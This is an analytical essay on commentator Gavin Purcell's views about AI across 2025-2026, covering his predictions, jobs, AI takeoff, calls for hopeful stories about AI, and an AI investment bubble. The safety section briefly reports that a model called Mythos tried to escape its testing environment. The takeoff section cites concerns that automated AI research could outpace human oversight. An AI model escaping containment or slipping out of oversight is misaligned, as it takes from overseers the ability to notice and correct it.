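In 2024 the best-known stories about AI were warnings, such as *The Terminator* and *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong, and Purcell wished for a hopeful one that was just as popular. He has kept making that case, though he now also expects AI to upend most people's work within a few years. His views are clearest in the newsletter issues he signs. The podcast's episode notes are weaker evidence because they also represent Pereira.

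### Three predictions for 2026

In the December 29, 2025 issue of AI For Humans, Purcell predicted that in 2026 more and more people would "vibecode" their own apps, describing what they want and letting an AI write the code, and that professional programmers would be in higher demand than ever. Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, had just written that he felt behind, and Purcell reasoned that getting the most out of such fast-changing tools would take a lot of specialists. He also recommended an essay on how AI might create jobs by Aaron Levie, a founder of the software company Box. The essay drew on the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises. Purcell said he is always looking for positive takes like this one.

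By March he had fulfilled the first half of the prediction himself by rebuilding the podcast's website, including its database, with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The half about jobs is harder to check because it would require hiring figures, which would combine AI's effect with everything else that affects technology hiring.

His second prediction was that a series made with AI video would start outside the streaming services and become a decent-sized mainstream hit. The nearest thing by early May was the microdrama, a soap opera in very short episodes. According to the episode notes in AI For Humans (2026), AI microdramas were growing very quickly in China and starting to reach the United States. But that same month Purcell told Ben Relles that such a series was still to come.

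Third, he predicted that 2026 would be the first year he and his readers saw a humanoid robot "in the wild", although he thought it would probably take more than five years for robots to be everywhere. In April he and Pereira reported that the American company Figure was making one robot an hour and that another, 1X, had opened a factory meant to produce 10,000 a year. Those figures give the prediction some support, but they don't show how many people have seen a robot on the street. The prediction was also hard to get wrong, because Purcell's own example was Rizzbot, a foul-mouthed entertainment robot that he already called "infamous".

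### "AI will be able to do what you do"

MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI For Humans* lists a November 2025 episode that Purcell and Pereira titled "AI Job Losses Are Real. Don't Panic (Yet)". Purcell was more alarming in the January 26 issue of AI For Humans, four weeks after predicting a boom for programmers. He told readers that within about five years "AI will be able to do what you do." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said at Davos that AI would write all code within a year, which Purcell called the canary in the coal mine for other everyday jobs.

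He nevertheless rejected the "permanent underclass" idea that people must get rich now because AI companies will soon take all the money. He suspected that plenty of companies and individuals would do well over the next 20 years by keeping up with the tools, though not people who were happy to clock in and out of a normal job. He expected "a golden age of opportunity for individuals". He advised people to try dozens of ideas instead of polishing one, set aside an hour a week to play with something new, and build small tools to fix daily annoyances. He had started building one himself, a slider for comparing two images.

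This doesn't strictly contradict the December prediction, which covered only 2026, but a boom for programmers would be short if coding is the first job to disappear. The argument for a golden age also has a gap, because customers won't need to pay much for software if AI makes it nearly free for anyone to build. And an AI that can do someone's job might well be able to come up with the ideas too. The slider is a good example of people making useful things for themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that they could make a living from them.

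### The takeoff essay

On February 9, 2026, Purcell defined AI takeoff for readers of AI For Humans as a period in which AI models improve much faster than ever before, "mostly because they can improve themselves." A post by Gabriel Peterson, a researcher on OpenAI's Sora, had made his skin crawl, partly because he thought Peterson might be right.

Compounding is the important part of the definition. A model that is good at AI research helps build a model that is better at it, and so on until progress is far faster than at the start. Purcell contrasted this with people, whose ability to learn has something of an upper limit. He also used a drawing by the blogger Tim Urban to show that life can feel normal just before an enormous change. That is true of exponential growth, but life also feels normal when no such change is coming.

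He then offered two pieces of evidence. Days after announcing its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic had released a version that ran 2.5 times faster. He also wrote that OpenAI's new GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model officially confirmed to have worked on itself. After the first example he wrote that "The AI takeoff is happening," but a few paragraphs later he discussed what to do "if" it happens.

Purcell feared that humans "will never catch up", because the gap between people and AI would widen every day. He urged readers to look at *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and, in one of two endings, AI wipes out humanity. He called it science fiction and "maybe a little too doomer-ish", but thought it gave a clear picture of a takeoff and of how people's lives might change.

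Purcell ended the essay by advising readers to work on creativity, relationships with other people, and owning something they helped to make. The advice about relationships is the strongest, because people may prefer human company however capable AI becomes. The advice about creativity depends on AI staying worse at it than people are. Purcell expected that to last a long time, but he also asked what it would mean to be human alongside superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He conceded that an AI might copy whatever a reader made, but thought making it would still be worthwhile.

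### Was it happening?

The faster Opus 4.6 isn't evidence of self-improvement. The figure of 2.5 measures how quickly the model produces an answer, not whether the answer is better or how soon Anthropic will have a better model. A company can make the same model answer sooner by running it differently.

GPT-5.3 Codex is more relevant, but "worked on itself" could describe a large or a small contribution. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* distinguishes AIs by how much of the work they do. An early coding assistant might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, later ones 5 or 50 percent, and an AI that could do anything humans do could do all of it. If the AI's share takes no time and the humans work at their usual pace, an AI that does 1 percent of the work speeds up the project by about 1 percent, and one that does half doubles the speed. Even a doubling isn't necessarily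 a takeoff, because progress keeps accelerating only if each new model adds enough to the research to make up for the easy discoveries running out.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* that recursive self-improvement was still to come, perhaps within two years. Better evidence came that November, when METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

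This is much closer to Purcell's definition than anything he had in February, since METR measured the rate of improvement and then asked what had caused it. It still covers only one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR's report was the main reason at least one forecaster, in a November 17 update to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

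Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

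So Purcell was roughly right about where AI was heading but announced too early that it had got there. On the podcast, the hosts used the term even more loosely. In April they titled an episode "The AI Hard Takeoff Is Here" because two people had supposedly used AI to build a company worth $1.8 billion, which has nothing to do with AI improving itself.

The essay also leaves out a risk that researchers were discussing at the time. A week earlier, Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) had covered a workshop on automating AI research. The participants worried that as AI did more of the work, people would oversee less of it, and that faster progress would make it harder for anyone to notice a misbehaving system and step in. Each problem would make the other worse. Purcell wrote about people falling behind AI mainly in their careers and sense of purpose, while the workshop participants worried about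 whether people could still correct it.

### The case for good news

Purcell made his fullest argument for optimistic stories in the February 23 issue of AI For Humans. He began with PostVisit, a website that helps patients collect and track the notes on their care. Michal Nedoszytko, a doctor, built it himself with Claude Code and came third in a programming contest. Purcell guessed that most readers had never heard of PostVisit.

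Purcell's audience had probably heard that AI was coming for their jobs. A viral post called "Something Big Is Happening" had described AI's effect on programming, and people in other jobs wondered if they were next. Purcell was more struck by a *New York Times* piece by the web developer Paul Ford because its examples were concrete. Ford had used AI to rebuild a personal website, which he would once have paid $25,000 for, and to convert a friend's data set, for which he would once have charged $350,000.

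Purcell argued that public opinion would turn quickly if people saw jobs disappear and AI companies grow richer, but saw little benefit themselves. He thought the next 12 to 18 months would be critical. The companies therefore needed to show people that AI would make "a real difference in their lives and the lives of their children", and perhaps to employ staff just to do that. He thought Sam Altman had just handled this badly by responding to a question about AI's energy use with how much energy it takes to raise a human.

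A skeptic could reply that Purcell was treating a substantive problem as a messaging problem. If people lose their jobs to AI and a few companies keep the gains, they are right to be angry, and a better story won't help them. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *My co-intelligent research with an AI has revealed* blamed "an economic structure that incentivizes narrow wins by a small number of companies". Even *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), which argues for the kind of hopeful account Purcell wants, starts with the harms, including deepfakes, the exploitation of data labelers, and companies profiting from creators' work without paying for it.

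Purcell wanted AI companies to produce more real advances as well as publicize them, and his examples were things AI could actually do. Better detection of Alzheimer's disease would matter to families even if a company announced it badly. He also admitted he found it easier to imagine unemployment rising than everyone sharing in the benefits.

But he didn't explain how the benefits would be shared, which is most of the problem, since a website for medical notes doesn't replace a salary. He had asked for substance, but he finished by telling the companies that they had "better get louder about it".

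He and Pereira returned to the subject in an April episode called "Everyone Hates AI. Now What?", after protests against data centers and the start of a Florida investigation into OpenAI. They discussed how stories about AI shape public opinion of it. Their episode notes ended less confidently than Purcell's essay had, with "EVERYBODY HATES AI. WE DON'T. BUT… MAYBE WE SHOULD?"

### Anthropic's stand

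The week after the essay on optimism, Anthropic and the US Department of War were in a public dispute. The department wanted "all lawful use" of Anthropic's models, while the company had red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that no statute addresses autonomous weapons, so "lawful" would have ruled out very little. The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made a deal with the department instead.

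Purcell headlined his March 2 issue of AI For Humans "Anthropic Takes A Stand As AI Changes... What's Next?" He summarized the dispute in a few lines, said that other outlets had covered it, and moved on to how readers could cope with the pace of change. He didn't say whether Anthropic was right, though the headline sounds approving. The headline also reflects only part of the story. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* covered both the government's decision and Anthropic's removal of one of its core safety commitments.

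The rest of the issue was about opportunity. Purcell described remaking the podcast's website, which would save him $20 a month, and a baseball pitcher who had used AI to build a tool for analyzing pitches. He encouraged readers to look for similar gaps in the field they knew best. He also warned that everything they were learning might be obsolete in five years, though in January he had told them that time spent on new tools compounds. Both can be true if the habit of learning lasts, which seems to be what he meant. He wrote that readers who came to expect change and even get excited about it would "be fine", though he could not know that.

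### Expertise and children

By June he was less reassuring. Three months earlier he had described expertise as the reader's secret sauce. Now, in an issue of AI For Humans about preparing for a "weird" future, he wrote that AI was learning people's skills overnight and would use them for a fraction of the cost. He also wrote, "all those years of hard-won expertise in a field… who cares."

He answered that people should stop measuring their worth by their jobs. He didn't know what children should study to be employable in 20 years, and thought anyone who claimed to know was selling something. He suggested raising them to be adaptable and comfortable as beginners, letting them get bored, and teaching them to use AI fluently while making sure they still get plenty of sports, music and dirt. He presented all this "with no certainty I'm right" and asked readers whether they wanted more of it.

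This is sensible advice about raising children, and most of it would apply without AI. It doesn't cover how a parent who loses a job would pay the mortgage.

Purcell was most hopeful about novelty. He called a model trained on existing human work "a map of the past" and thought that people, being irrational, would go on producing most of what was truly new. But people also learn from what already exists, and a model can combine old material in ways nobody has tried. He had opened the same issue with the news that, according to detection analysis, several winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize were very likely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if this one was right, judges looking for original fiction had chosen AI-generated stories. Purcell allowed that AI might eventually catch up.

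### Safety and regulation

In his signed essays from the first half of 2026, Purcell wrote much more about work than about AI escaping human control. In the takeoff essay he wrote that he wanted to believe in "some level of balance with the machines". In June he mentioned government intervention only as one of several minor setbacks, joking about the "weird Friday-night government letters" that had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model.

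The podcast covered both subjects more directly. In April the hosts discussed Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release and that had tried to escape its testing environment. In the show notes they wrote, "MYTHOS IS TOO POWERFUL… BUT WE WANT IT STILL. SORRY." In May, after a report that the White House might require approval of new models before release, the notes advertised a discussion of whether Anthropic's "scare tactics" had worked. Relles filled in that week for Pereira, who was moving abroad, so the phrase is somewhat more likely to reflect Purcell's view. But it is promotional copy, and it doesn't show whether he favored the approvals.

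In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

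Searches found no comment by Purcell on Coxon's resignation, though he may have discussed it on his podcast or in his weekly newsletter. His views on Coxon's warning, the likelihood of extinction and OpenAI's pause are not established.

### The bubble

On October 29, 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion in market value, its worst day ever. The November 2 issue of AI For Humans explained why. In the previous quarter, Alphabet had brought in about $42 billion in cash and spent about $51 billion on capital projects, mostly data centers and the chips inside them. That left it roughly $9 billion short, when Wall Street had expected a shortfall of less than $3 billion. Google had also said that its AI search was reducing the ordinary search advertising that pays for this spending.

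"I think we're in an AI investment bubble," the issue continues. The "I" may be Purcell, as in the signed issues, but the only byline is "AI For Humans". The issue argues that a bubble forms when money pours into something much faster than it can be paid back, which can happen even if the technology is real and useful. Alphabet's revenue was still up 25 percent on the year before, and its cloud customers wanted more computing power than they could get. Purcell and Pereira had made a similar argument in April, when OpenAI missed its user and revenue targets. They suspected that the resulting panic "conflates AI capability with the business of AI."

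The distinction is sound and corrects a common mistake, since a falling share price is little evidence of whether a model works. But the technology and the investment are linked. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, and only Microsoft had covered its spending with its own cash in the latest quarter. If investors lost patience, existing models would work as well as before, but companies might charge more for them and take longer to build the next ones.
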